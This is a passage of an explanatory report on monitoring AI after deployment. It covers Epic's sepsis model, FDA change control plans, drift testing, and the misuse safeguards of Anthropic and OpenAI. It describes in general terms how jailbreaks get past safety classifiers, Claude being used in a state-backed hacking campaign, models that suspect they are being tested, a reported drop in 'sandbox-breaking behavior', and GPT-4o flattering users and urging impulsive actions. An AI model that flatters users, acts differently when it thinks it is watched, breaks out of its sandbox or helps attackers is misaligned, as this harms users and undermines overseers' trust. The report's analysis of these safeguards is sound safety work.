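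A quicker check would probably have reassured a hospital. Staff see the alerts but not the cases the model misses, and an alert for a patient already on antibiotics looks like a success. If the hospital had compared each patient's highest score with the final diagnosis, it could have got a figure like the 0.87 in the first row, which is better than Epic claimed.

### The second version

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it had begun developing a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. The new version reached customers in August 2022. It uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on organ damage and suspected infection, and hospitals can adjust the model to their own past patients.

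*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own measurements of 0.83 to 0.86. The old version, which kept running silently, scored between 0.65 and 0.84 and did worse than the new one at every site.

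However, hospitals needed different alert levels to catch the same share of sepsis cases. The University of Michigan had to alert at a score of 14 to catch 60% of cases, whereas Emory Healthcare in Georgia could wait until 37. At Emory's level, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%. The researchers therefore recommend that every hospital validate the model on its own patients.

False alarms also remain common. Depending on the site, between 74% and 87% of the patients whom the new version flagged did not develop sepsis. The new version performs worse when researchers judge every score separately instead of one result per hospital stay. In another group of patients, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.86 per hospitalisation but 0.62 per score, with roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Nurses have to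 deal with alerts one at a time, so the per-score results are closer to the work the model creates.

By Epic's count, 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the old version and found an AUROC of 0.65, so the Michigan result can't be put down to bad luck at a single site. The differences between hospitals were very large.

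### Change control plans

Many other medical AI products do go through FDA review. Most take the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This suits a device that stays the same, but a manufacturer may want to retrain an AI model every few months, and a new application for each significant update would take a lot of time.

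In a *predetermined change control plan*, submitted with its original application, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and how the changes could affect benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, 2024) and a further final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance covers the main routes to market and sets out when a change still needs a new application.

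Take a hypothetical program that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The FDA has cleared it for two brands of scanner, and the manufacturer expects to add a third. Its plan might read as follows:

- **Change:** retrain the model with X-rays from the new scanner. The program's task stays the same.
- **Test:** run the retrained model on X-rays from the new scanner that played no part in training and that three radiologists have labelled. Repeat the original test for the two older brands.
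- **Acceptable result:** for the new scanner, the 95% confidence interval for the share of collapsed lungs found must lie entirely above 85%, and the interval for the share of healthy lungs correctly cleared must lie entirely above 90%. For the older brands, neither share may fall by more than one percentage point.
- **If the test fails:** keep the existing version on sale and don't support the new scanner.

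Suppose the test includes 400 collapsed lungs and the retrained model finds 364 of them, or 91%. The lower end of the interval is about 88%, so the model passes this part of the test. If the test includes only 50 collapsed lungs and the model finds 46, the rate rises to 92%, but the lower end of the interval drops to about 81% and the model fails. Because the manufacturer committed to the interval beforehand, it can't release the update on the strength of the 92%. If the manufacturer later wants the program to look for tumours too, it has to go back to the FDA, since the plan doesn't mention them.

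The acceptance test applies to changes that the manufacturer makes. If a hospital begins to treat older patients or changes how it takes X-rays, the program may get worse without any update to trigger the test. Catching such drift takes separate monitoring with its own alert levels. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, gives an example in which staff review a model's accuracy every quarter, overall and for subgroups of patients, and revalidate the model if its AUROC falls below 0.72 or the condition's prevalence changes by more than 10%. Under that rule, the Epic model's AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan would have led to revalidation, but only if the hospital had left out the late scores. Including them raised the AUROC to 0.87, which would have passed.

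Few manufacturers have used change control plans. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) were reported to have one.

The FDA is still working out what to expect of monitoring in general. In September 2025 it asked the public how manufacturers and hospitals measure the performance of AI devices in real use. In Compliance's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists monitoring triggers and response protocols among the topics, both of which vague monitoring promises leave out. Newberger (2025), in *Request for Comments*, quotes the agency's interest in detecting "changes in input and output" and gives 1 December 2025 as the closing date. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* says it is for discussion only and does not announce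 future requirements. The United States therefore has a detailed procedure for approving updates in advance, but no counterpart to the monitoring plan that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

### How common monitoring is

A 2024 review by Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* examined the public approval documents of 692 AI devices and found that 9.0% contained a prospective study for surveillance after release. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites the review for the widely repeated claim that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA have a plan for such surveillance. A prospective study is narrower than a plan, and a manufacturer may monitor its product without saying so in its approval documents. The figure therefore mainly shows how little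 the public can learn about monitoring when a device is approved.

Less is known about what hospitals do. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis models without validating them on their own patients, and cite a 2025 survey of US hospitals by Paige Nong and colleagues. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, claims that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. This claim is a judgement and not a survey result, though it fits the history of the sepsis model.

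Reports of harm are too limited to make up fully for missing monitoring. Manufacturers and hospitals send reports about devices to an FDA database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* analyses the reports on AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023 and finds many of the reports incomplete, vague or misleading. The database also leaves out the risks that matter most for AI, such as differences between the patients in the training data and those the device is used on.

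Recall rates for AI medical devices appear low. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%) were recalled, at a median of 1.2 years after authorisation. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 5.8% of AI devices cleared up to July 2023 were recalled and 5.2% had reported adverse events, both lower than for other devices on the 510(k) route.

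AI devices may really be safer, since many only analyse images and never touch the patient. But their failures are also harder to notice. A nurse can see that a pump has broken, but when a program overlooks a tumour, the hospital may find out a year later, if at all, and may not connect the late diagnosis with the program.

Weak testing before release seems to make recalls more likely. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in June 2026, finds that devices without a clinical performance study have a higher risk of recall. The study is observational, and manufacturers that skip clinical studies may also be careless in other ways that lead to recalls. Even fewer devices have been tested for whether they help patients, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

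### When treatment changes the outcome

To monitor a model properly, a hospital needs to know what was actually wrong with each patient. As the NIST survey found for AI systems in general, that information often arrives late or not at all. For example, doctors don't order a biopsy for a patient who appears healthy and has a negative result from the model.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes how clinicians act on a prediction to prevent the outcome and thereby change the data the hospital later uses to judge the model. Suppose that 50 patients on a ward would develop sepsis without early treatment. A sepsis model flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 50, and early antibiotics protect 20 of the 40. The hospital then records 20 sepsis cases among the flagged patients and 10 among the rest. The model appears to have caught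 67% of cases when it actually caught 80%, and 20% of its alerts appear correct when 40% actually were. More effective treatment would lower both apparent figures further.

Alerts can also distort the records in the opposite direction. Under Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a clinician has ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both for a patient who has organ damage from another cause. The patient then meets the definition, so the alert appears correct. A septic patient whom nobody treats is never counted. Wong and colleagues looked for such an effect by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new version arrived, and found no significant difference. This makes a large distortion less likely, but the four health systems had already used the old model's alerts, so the earlier rates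 were subject to the same influence.

The cleanest solution is to run the model for a while with its scores hidden from clinicians, then compare the scores with patients' outcomes. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions this way, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. This is easier to do before a hospital starts using the alerts. Afterward, the hospital has to estimate what would have happened without treatment, which Ansari and colleagues try to do with causal inference.

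### Monitoring with few labels

Dolin and colleagues propose a way to monitor predictive models when confirmed diagnoses, or *labels*, are scarce. They criticise current practice, in which clinicians occasionally check average accuracy by hand. They want hospitals to instead run a series of statistical tests that compare data from before and after release, each with a known probability of a false alarm.

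The paper first distinguishes different kinds of drift. In *covariate shift*, the patients or measurements change, but a patient with given measurements is as likely to have the disease as before. This might happen to a sepsis model when its hospital opens a ward for the elderly. In *concept drift*, the same measurements indicate a different likelihood of disease. For example, if doctors start giving antibiotics routinely before surgery, a prescription becomes weaker evidence of infection. In *label shift*, the disease becomes more or less common while patients who have it look the same as before, as with flu in winter.

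A hospital can test for a change in inputs without any labels by comparing recent measurements with those from before release, and it could run this test automatically every week. A detected change doesn't mean that the model has got worse. If patients are now older, for example, the model may work just as well on them. The test can also miss concept drift, a change in how measurements relate to diagnoses, because the measurements themselves may look the same. The hospital can detect concept drift only once it has diagnoses to compare with the measurements.

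The second stage therefore tests performance directly. The hospital sets either a minimum accuracy or the largest drop it will accept from the model's accuracy before release, and raises an alarm if there is strong evidence that the model has crossed this limit. Choosing the limit is a medical decision, which the paper leaves to the user.

Labels are the bottleneck because reviewers must read many records to confirm enough sepsis cases. Suppose a hospital requires its sepsis model to flag at least 75% of septic patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 65%, and no more than a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the model has fallen below 75%, the hospital needs about 124 patients with confirmed sepsis. About 3.3% of visits involved sepsis in the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. At that rate, reviewers would have to read about 3,800 randomly chosen records,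 which would take more than 600 hours at ten minutes each. Detecting a fall to 73% would require about 2,950 septic patients and some 90,000 records.

Dolin and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce this work. One is for the hospital to choose which records to label, such as those on which several models disagree, since these are likely to be the most informative. Reading only difficult cases would make the model look worse than it is, so the test has to account for how the hospital chose them. The paper cites earlier work by some of its authors that does this and keeps the promised error rates.

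The other way is to use substitutes for a proper diagnosis, such as laboratory results or billing codes. The paper warns that these can be inaccurate and become less reliable over time. For example, a hospital that monitored Epic's first model with billing codes would have repeated Epic's original mistake and might have found nothing wrong.

Average accuracy can also hide a decline in one group of patients. Testing each group separately can reveal the decline, but it also produces more false alarms. A hospital that tests 20 groups every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect about one false alarm a month even when nothing has changed. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that limit false alarms across many tests. Small groups also contain few confirmed cases, so a real decline among them may take a long time to detect.

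The proposal is a position paper that lists the shortage of labels, gradual decline and the search for affected groups as open problems. It also leaves causal questions to later work, so a significant drop in measured accuracy could still mean that doctors have become better at acting on the alerts. The framework does not yet cover language models.

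## Misuse safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI

Unlike a hospital monitoring a sepsis model for unintended errors, a developer monitoring for misuse faces people who hide what they are doing and change their methods when the safeguards improve. The developer's pre-release tests can therefore go out of date even if the model and the product stay the same. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, both have policies that call for stronger safeguards, including monitoring, when a model has a dangerous ability.

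### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Since 2023, Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions linked capability thresholds to standards of protection called *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs). A model reached the ASL-3 threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

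Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not yet determined whether the model reached the threshold for ASL-3, but could not rule it out because Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on related tests. When Anthropic announced the change, it explained that its policy required the stronger standard unless the company had shown that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

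The standard set seven requirements for deployment. Anthropic had to map the threats, build several layers of defence, and have skilled people attack the safeguards (*red-teaming*). It also had to fix weaknesses quickly, vet any users it exempted from the safeguards, and cover copies of the model that run on partners' systems. The seventh requirement was monitoring, for which Anthropic had to specify in advance the evidence "that would show the system is operating within the accepted risk range" and regularly review the system's performance.

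Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) sets out how the company interpreted these requirements. Anthropic saw no solid statistics to support a numerical limit on the risk, so it set none and concentrated on the path to harm it considered most likely, in which someone uses a *jailbreak*, a technique that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. A *universal* jailbreak works on most questions in a field. Anthropic expects a would-be attacker without expertise to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works only once, or that makes the answers much worse, would be of little use.

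The main defence is a set of *classifiers*, language models that read what users write and what Claude answers, and block dangerous content in real time. At launch they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Slower, more accurate monitors review conversations afterwards. They can't stop an answer, but they help Anthropic estimate how often the classifiers miss dangerous content and how often they block harmless requests. Anthropic also pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, and hires firms to search public forums and black markets for others. When it learns of one, it retrains the classifiers.

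### What the tests supported

Much of the evidence came from a public challenge to get past an earlier version of the classifiers. Of 339 people who got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, only four obtained answers to all eight. Those four spent an estimated average of 50 hours each. Anthropic warns that the classifiers it later deployed might be easier to defeat because they were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests.

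The company also ran automated tests on the classifiers it planned to release. They blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 examples. Anthropic had produced the examples by applying known jailbreak techniques to 25 biology questions so, as with the medicine chatbot's question templates, the result is weaker evidence than 10,000 independent trials would be. It also reveals little about techniques that nobody has invented yet.

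Anthropic tested whether it could repair the classifiers quickly, using about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, sorted by date. It generated variations on the older half, trained a classifier on them and tested it on the newer half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false alarm rate on one set of difficult science questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another one to two hours, though deploying a new classifier could take days.

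Anthropic predicted from this evidence that, in real use, highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This prediction works much like a safety performance indicator.

The prediction also shows why speed of repair matters. One day in ten is about 36 days a year. If public jailbreaks don't overlap and Anthropic needs five days to repair the classifiers after each one, it can tolerate about seven a year, or three or four if it needs ten days. The calculation leaves out jailbreaks that people keep to themselves, which Anthropic considers less likely to cause harm, partly because it expects bounty hunters to find the same weaknesses.

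Several other assumptions have to hold as well, and Anthropic promised to check them.

| Assumption | Planned check |
| --- | --- |
| Attackers need weeks or months of help | Reassess the threat with experts |
| Highly effective public jailbreaks are rare | Bug bounty, searches of forums and black markets |
| The classifiers cover the dangerous topics | Expert advice, patterns of use |
| Exempted users keep their access secure | Searches for leaked credentials |
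| Safeguards work equally well in every product | Repeated tests across products |
| The bounty is worth more than a black-market sale | Compare prices, count active bounty hunters |

If any of these changed enough to weaken the argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, had to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. Anthropic promised to reassess the whole argument at least once a year, and to consider the same factors before releasing a significantly different model or a new kind of access.

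This is much more complete than a general promise to watch for misuse, because it names an indicator, a responsible person and a deadline. But the alert level is vague. Anthropic wrote that it would consider costly measures if jailbreaks were available "far more frequently" than expected, but didn't say whether that meant one day in four or one day in two. It also described its list of possible responses as illustrations, not commitments. The 30-day deadline is loose too. With an allowance of one day in ten, a single jailbreak that stayed open that long would use up most of the year's total.

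The recall of the slower monitors is another open question. Anthropic planned to estimate it by running them on its bug bounty, where it knows people are trying to get past the classifiers, and seeing how many attempts the monitors catch. This is a sensible approach, but bounty hunters, unlike real attackers, have no reason to hide from the monitors.

### What version 3.0 changed

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0 but kept the existing safeguards. Under version 3.4 (2026), in force since July, the company must maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, with classifiers at least as robust as the first ones. It must also continue to vet exempted users and to assess jailbreaks through red-teaming, bounties and outside intelligence.

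But the new policy no longer lists the seven requirements, including the one to specify evidence in advance. Instead, Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report* describing its safeguards and the remaining risk every three to six months. It must then act in line with that description or report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later Risk Report. A report may leave out developments from the 30 days before publication. If Anthropic weakened a safeguard at the start of those 30 days, the public might not find out for about seven months.

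The thresholds also changed. Anthropic's policy now distinguishes help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2). A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Radiological and nuclear weapons no longer appear.

The most controversial change was that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. Williams and Freund describe the company's reasoning in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, it would lose influence and the world might end up less safe. It also feared that a rule that made crossing a threshold very burdensome would tempt it to deny having crossed one.

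Williams and Freund accept much of this argument. They point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor lacked similar ones, and they prefer honesty about what a company will do to a promise it won't keep. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have attracted far more attention than publishing a report of high risk. They also note that Anthropic sets its own goals and largely judges its own progress.

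The loss of the pause commitment matters for monitoring because a pause was the strongest response available. Version 3.4 still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations that depend on what competitors do, but both involve models that could automate AI research. A finding that the biological safeguards had failed would not by itself trigger either delay. Anthropic says it remains free to pause at any time, but this does not commit it to pausing.

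Anthropic had loosened its rules before when they proved hard to follow. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It argued, plausibly, that the short interval had led to rushed tests. In the same update, it stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, because such tests can miss new risks or raise needless alarms. It would instead argue for each model that it was still far enough from the threshold.

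### What the latest system cards report

Anthropic now sells its most capable model in two forms. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has strict safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos is the same model with fewer restrictions, for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. When a request triggers Fable's safeguards, a weaker model answers instead. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's June announcement of the first pair, reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic acknowledges that some of these requests are harmless.

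In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 placed the model at CB-1 but below CB-2, a judgment the company held "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion. The company nevertheless gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it had built for Fable.

Version 5.2 of both models followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card. Expert teams used Mythos on difficult biological problems, and graders estimated that reproducing their reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again judged the model to be below CB-2. thezvi agrees, but asks what score would have led to the opposite decision. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell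 whether the next model crosses the threshold or whether Anthropic has moved it.

The safeguards also became less intrusive. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the drop in blocks can't confirm that. If 20 of every 1,000 blocked requests were dangerous, the about 600 blocks remaining after the change might include all 20 or only 12. Checking Anthropic's claim requires running both versions on the same dangerous requests and comparing their recall, which is the share of those requests that each version blocks.

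Evaluation awareness complicates the decision about the threshold. According to Help Net Security, both 5.2 models were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### The UK principles for evaluating safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* in February 2025. They ask a developer to work through five steps:

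1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and whom they must stop.
2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Collect evidence on whether they are sufficient.
4. Plan how to assess them after deployment.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan together meet the requirements in the first step.

The fourth step commits the developer to checking, after release, whether its safeguards still justify the decision to release the model. The plan should cover how often the developer will repeat its assessment, which events call for an extra one, and what it will do if the safeguards prove inadequate. For example, a developer might hire a new red team every three months and whenever somebody publishes a new kind of jailbreak. If the team defeated the safeguards in less than 20 hours, the developer would restrict the model to vetted users until it had fixed the safeguards.

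Because the fifth step covers the plan as well as the test results, a developer can't justify a release with a good red-teaming result alone. It also has to show that it would notice if that result stopped being true. Anthropic's ASL-3 report contains all five elements in some form, but its plan has nothing as definite as the 20 hours in the example. The principles don't give such a number either, so the developer has to choose and defend one.

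### A safety case with numbers

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) shows how a developer could estimate misuse risk numerically. Its hypothetical developer pays a red team to defeat the safeguards, measures the effort this takes, and enters the result into an *uplift model*. The model estimates how much the AI system adds to the risk of serious harm after the safeguards have deterred some people from misusing it. The developer repeats the measurement during deployment, so the estimate changes as attackers learn.

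A simplified version needs four quantities. Let *N* be the number of people per year who attempt some catastrophic crime. Let *p*₀ be each person's chance of success without the AI system and *p*₁ the chance with its full help. Finally, let *f* be the share of these people who would put in the effort needed to defeat the safeguards. Everyone else carries on without the system. The expected number of extra successful crimes per year is then

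*N* × *f* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

Suppose that 200 people a year make the attempt, and that the AI system would raise their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. Without safeguards, *f* is 1 and the system adds 0.8 successful crimes a year. The developer will accept at most 0.1. Its red team needs 50 hours to get past the safeguards, and experts estimate that 10% of attackers would persist that long, so *f* is 0.1. With safeguards, the system would add 200 × 0.1 × 0.004, or 0.08, successful crimes a year, so the developer releases it.

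Four months later, the red team finds a method that takes only 10 hours. The experts think 30% of attackers would spend that long, which raises the added risk to 0.24 a year, more than twice the limit. Leaving the weakness open for a full year would add 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16 to the risk, and the developer has only 0.02 to spare, so it can leave it open for at most one eighth of a year, or about 46 days. That allowance also has to cover any later weaknesses that year.

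The calculation specifies every part of a monitoring commitment. The indicator is the number of hours the red team needs, and the alert level and deadline both follow from the accepted risk. In Anthropic's ASL-3 plan, by contrast, the 30 days don't follow from any stated limit.

But the inputs are mostly guesses. Nobody has good data on how many people attempt such crimes, and a red team may be more or less skilled than real attackers. If 20% of attackers, rather than 10%, would spend 50 hours, the added risk on the first day is 0.16 and the developer should not have released the system. Anthropic rejected a numerical target for this reason.

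The objection applies more to the absolute level of risk than to changes in it. If *N* is really 400, both results double, but the new weakness still triples the risk. A developer that distrusts its estimate of 0.08 can still commit to acting when the figure doubles. Making the estimate would also require the developer to write down its guesses about attackers, so experts could dispute them. A qualitative argument depends on similar guesses, but they are harder to see.

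### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The case tests Anthropic's general monitoring for misuse rather than the ASL-3 classifiers, which targeted biological weapons. Anthropic was monitoring for cyberattacks even though, as Williams and Freund note, its policy at the time had no formal threshold for them and listed them only as a capability under assessment.

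Anthropic says it detected suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days, it investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It published its findings on 13 November.

Before Anthropic stopped it, the group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It had broken into a small number of them and taken data. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the work, while people made the main decisions. It describes thousands of requests, often several per second. No human operator could match that pace, and a monitor might have detected it earlier.

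Through monitoring, Anthropic's own staff found the campaign and ended the group's access, but they didn't prevent the first intrusions. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long the group operated unnoticed. They also can't estimate from one success what share of such campaigns monitoring catches.

Security specialists criticised the evidence. The researcher Kevin Beaumont and others objected that Anthropic had published no *indicators of compromise*, the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations use to check whether the same attackers have reached them. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, doubted that attackers could get so much autonomous work out of a model when ordinary users struggled to. Anthropic also had to correct its first account, which gave the request rate as thousands per second. Others suspected Anthropic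 of exaggerating the threat to promote its products or encourage regulation.

The criticism casts more doubt on how autonomous Claude was than on whether the campaign took place. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a discovery, which limits how far anyone could rely on Claude. Without the traces, however, the public cannot independently check what the company's monitoring found or how quickly. Anthropic said afterwards that it had improved its detection and was working on ways to spot autonomous attacks earlier.

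### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets two capability thresholds for cyberattacks. A model is at the *High* level if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It is at the *Critical* level if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

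OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model it rates High. For a model it rates Critical, it also needs them during development, because such a model could do damage before any customer uses it. OpenAI can argue that its safeguards against malicious users are adequate by showing that the model resists misuse, that OpenAI monitors use and responds to abuse, and that only people it trusts can use the riskiest abilities.

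These measures depend on one another. A security professional testing a company's defences asks many of the same questions as a criminal, so a monitor that only reads the conversation will either flag the professional or miss the criminal. Information about who the user is can help distinguish them, but criminals can still steal a vetted user's account or lie when they apply, which is why Anthropic continues to monitor the users it exempts.

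In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without proof that the model had reached the threshold, as Anthropic had done with Opus 4. It monitored use for signs of attacks, sent some suspicious requests to a less capable model, and began a program, Trusted Access for Cyber, that let verified security professionals get fuller access.

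### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, which campaigns for accountability in the AI industry, soon accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own rules required. The Preparedness Framework also calls for safeguards against *misalignment*, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving people or sabotaging research. The Midas Project argued that these safeguards became mandatory once OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity, and that releasing it without them violated SB 53, the California law on large AI developers.

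OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied with the framework, though it considered the wording ambiguous. It interpreted the framework as requiring the additional safeguards only for models that combine High cyber ability with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that indirect tests and the judgment of its experts, including its internal safety advisory group, showed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

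OpenAI's reading makes sense as risk management, since a model that can't pursue a plan for long is less able to carry out a harmful one. But a rule with two conditions needs a good test for each, and OpenAI had only indirect tests for the second condition. It also clarified the rule in the system card for the model in question. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that OpenAI could have changed its framework before the release if the wording didn't match what the company intended.

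*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) explains that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A vague framework is therefore legally safer for the company than a precise one. If OpenAI's framework had required a specific monitor with a stated recall for every High model, the Midas Project could have checked whether GPT-5.3-Codex had one.

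### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers before Anthropic rewrote its own in 2026. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall without new science.

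The standard for monitoring pairs each risk indicator, such as a model's score on a test of biological knowledge, with a safeguard indicator, such as the share of dangerous requests that a classifier blocks. If the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the safeguard indicator must meet its own, and the company must keep checking that it does. If the safeguards fall short, the company should pause until they are good enough.

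The scoring counts this continuous monitoring as part of *risk treatment*, together with the safeguards themselves. The median for risk treatment was 21%, and the best achievable score was again 54%. The study finds a more basic gap in how companies define the risk they are willing to accept. Every company scored below 25% on this, often because its thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. A company that hasn't defined acceptable risk can't derive an alert level from it, so weak monitoring commitments partly result from weak criteria.

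Stelling and colleagues score what the frameworks promise, which may differ from what companies do, so a low score doesn't prove that a company monitors badly. They also acknowledge that scoring involves judgment. Scoring a framework alone can miss commitments that a company publishes elsewhere, such as Anthropic's prediction about public jailbreaks, which appeared in a separate report on a particular set of safeguards. AI developers have also had only a few years to develop practices that aviation built up over decades. Still, a regulator or customer can only hold a company to what it has written down, and phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" leave the company free to do nothing.

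Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has similar wording. When a model reaches one of the framework's capability thresholds, the company reviews a safety case before making the model generally available. It may later update the safety case and the safeguards if post-market monitoring shows this is necessary, and it submits major updates to the safety case for internal review. The clause ties monitoring to the argument that justified the release, as UL 4600 does for self-driving vehicles. But it doesn't specify which observations would require an update or how soon the company would have to act.

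## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT worse by updating GPT-4o, its default model. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them against their own interest. The update had done well in the company's tests, but OpenAI withdrew it five days after the rollout began.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this example in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI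 employees.

### What changed in training

OpenAI trains each update partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several *reward signals* rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

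In a made-up example of how this can happen, a user presents a poor business plan, and training compares an honest answer with a flattering one. The main signal gives the honest answer 0.9 and the flattering one 0.6, while signals based on approval give them 0.5 and 0.9. If one change makes approval a quarter of the total reward, the honest answer still wins, by 0.80 to 0.68. If another change adds a further quarter, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70, a problem that testing either change alone would not have revealed.

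### The tests before release

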